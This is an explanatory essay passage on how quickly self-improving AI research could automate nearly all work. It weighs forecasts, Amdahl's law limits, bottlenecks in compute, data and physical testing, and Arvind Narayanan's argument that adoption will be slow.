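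Even if the forecast is right, it covers only desk work. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for a similar milestone, assuming it arrives this century. The panel had not seen METR's report, but that report moved the AI Futures Project's forecast by a year or two, so it is unlikely to close the gap of more than twenty years between the two forecasts.

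### What could slow the process down

An old result about computer programs, known as Amdahl's law, limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up part of a process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 on thinking, coding and writing, and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the 90 days of work instant, the project still takes 10 days. More generally, if a share *a* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same,

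speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

When *a* is 90 percent, the speed-up is 5.3 if *k* is 10, and it stays below 10 however large *k* becomes. In the survey's feedback argument, progress becomes more than ten times faster. For that to happen, AI would have to take over more than 90 percent of the work by this measure, or speed up the rest as well.

If people on their own would need 50 years to work out how to automate the remaining jobs, even a tenfold speed-up would cut that to five. If AI also chose experiments so well that a project needed only half as much computing, the 10 days of waiting could shrink to five, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from tenfold to 20-fold.

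The example is also too favorable to AI because it assumes that computing power sits idle while people think. A company that already keeps all its chips busy can't run more experiments just because it has more researchers. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used before, each would have a thousandth as much computing power as each person had, and they would need some of those chips to run on. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, more often than anything else. Some participants thought companies could solve this by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

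Researchers who are short of computing power can still use what they have more efficiently. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computing has. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million, in which case companies would have a strong reason to move chips to automated researchers. But people found those algorithms by running experiments, which may need to get larger as models do. METR found no bottleneck at twice the normal speed, but there may still be one at ten times the normal speed.

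Data came up in five interviews as another possible limit. One company researcher thought it might limit how far AI systems can improve themselves. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but data on how old wiring behaves has to be collected from real wiring.

Physical tests are harder to speed up. The sceptical PhD student pointed out that proving a new drug works can take months or years in a laboratory, however quickly someone thought of it. Engineers can sometimes save time by running many tests at once. Driving the 275 million miles needed to show that a driverless car is as safe as a person would take 10,000 cars 55 days at 500 miles a day each. But giving a treatment to five times as many people for one year can't show whether it prevents disease for five years. If wiring installed by a robot fails only after a decade,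 engineers can heat and strain samples to age them faster, but this may not reproduce the effects of ten years behind a wall.

Factories take time to build as well, but this delays adoption more than feasibility.

These limits could make automation take decades rather than months, which matters a great deal to anyone planning a career. But none of them makes any job impossible to automate, and machines would still eventually be able to do nearly all the work.

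### Whether the skill would carry over

Anyone who doubts feasibility has to dispute the fourth or fifth step. A system could be superhuman at AI research and still be poor at much else. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that models are "spiky", excelling at mathematics but much weaker at creative writing, and suggested that more even abilities would make rapid self-improvement more likely. A company researcher observed that AI companies have far less expertise in every other field than in AI. He was explaining why they would sell their models to outsiders instead of automating everything themselves, but it is also a reason to doubt that they could automate everything quickly.

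A superhuman research system could design a better robot hand and a better way to train it, but it might still lack information needed to automate an electrician's work. It couldn't work out just by reasoning in a data center what customers in a particular town mean when they ask for "a few more sockets", or what builders there left behind the walls in 1960.

The reply is that a research system only needs to build a machine that can learn the job, which is what Nilsson wanted AI researchers to do. Human apprentices learn to wire houses in a few years, from far less experience than current robots need. People therefore already have a method of learning this efficiently, and finding one that works in machines is the kind of problem a superhuman AI researcher should be good at. This is a strong argument that the remaining jobs could be automated, but weaker evidence that they would be automated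 soon, since the machines might also need something like an apprenticeship.

*Self-Improving AI* (2025) describes AI that rewrites its own code as "still in its infancy" and recommends that people and AI do research together. Even so, it predicts that AI will surpass humans by a large margin "in all task metrics" in the long run.

### Narayanan's argument

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but to take effect slowly, as electricity did while people turned it into products and then reorganised their work around them. He allows that self-improving AI could break this pattern and thinks people should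 take that possibility seriously.

His first piece of evidence is software. A year earlier, many people had expected programmers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all code. Narayanan says many companies have since reached roughly that point and still need their programmers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users benefit. He expects the same in AI research. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research work AI does at each of several levels of automation, with the highest level still at zero. He doesn't think the chart implies that an intelligence explosion is close, since handing a task to AI is different from automating it fully, and neither necessarily makes the field progress faster.

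He also thinks that individual productivity is a poor guide to scientific progress. By most measures, he says, science has slowed down while individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and gets similar ideas. This objection concerns the speed of research in the second step of the argument, where companies get a huge research effort by copying one system. A million unoriginal researchers would still make discoveries, but perhaps fewer than a million times as many as one researcher.

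He argues that once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can give it to AI. They are left with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, such as noticing that two teams have misunderstood each other. He therefore expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can define.

Most of this is about adoption. If everyone kept their job for years after machines became able to do it, Narayanan's prediction would be right without contradicting any survey forecast about feasibility. He also thinks it is good for people to keep some of this work because it keeps them in control, but that is a reason to choose not to automate it even if machines could do it.

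How much the claim about work between tasks bears on feasibility depends on how much of this work there is. Near-complete automation could still happen if it makes up 5 percent of what people do, but if it makes up 30 percent, machines that did everything else would fall well short. Nobody has measured the share. Being hard to specify will probably not protect this work for long, since machine learning became useful precisely where people could not write down the steps.

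AI research should provide the first clear test. A company could do without its human researchers only if AI also handled the work between tasks, so the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher would, by definition, have overcome Narayanan's bottleneck in at least one occupation. The project expects this in 2027. If several years later AI does every task that companies can specify, but they are still hiring researchers for the work between tasks, the evidence will favor Narayanan.
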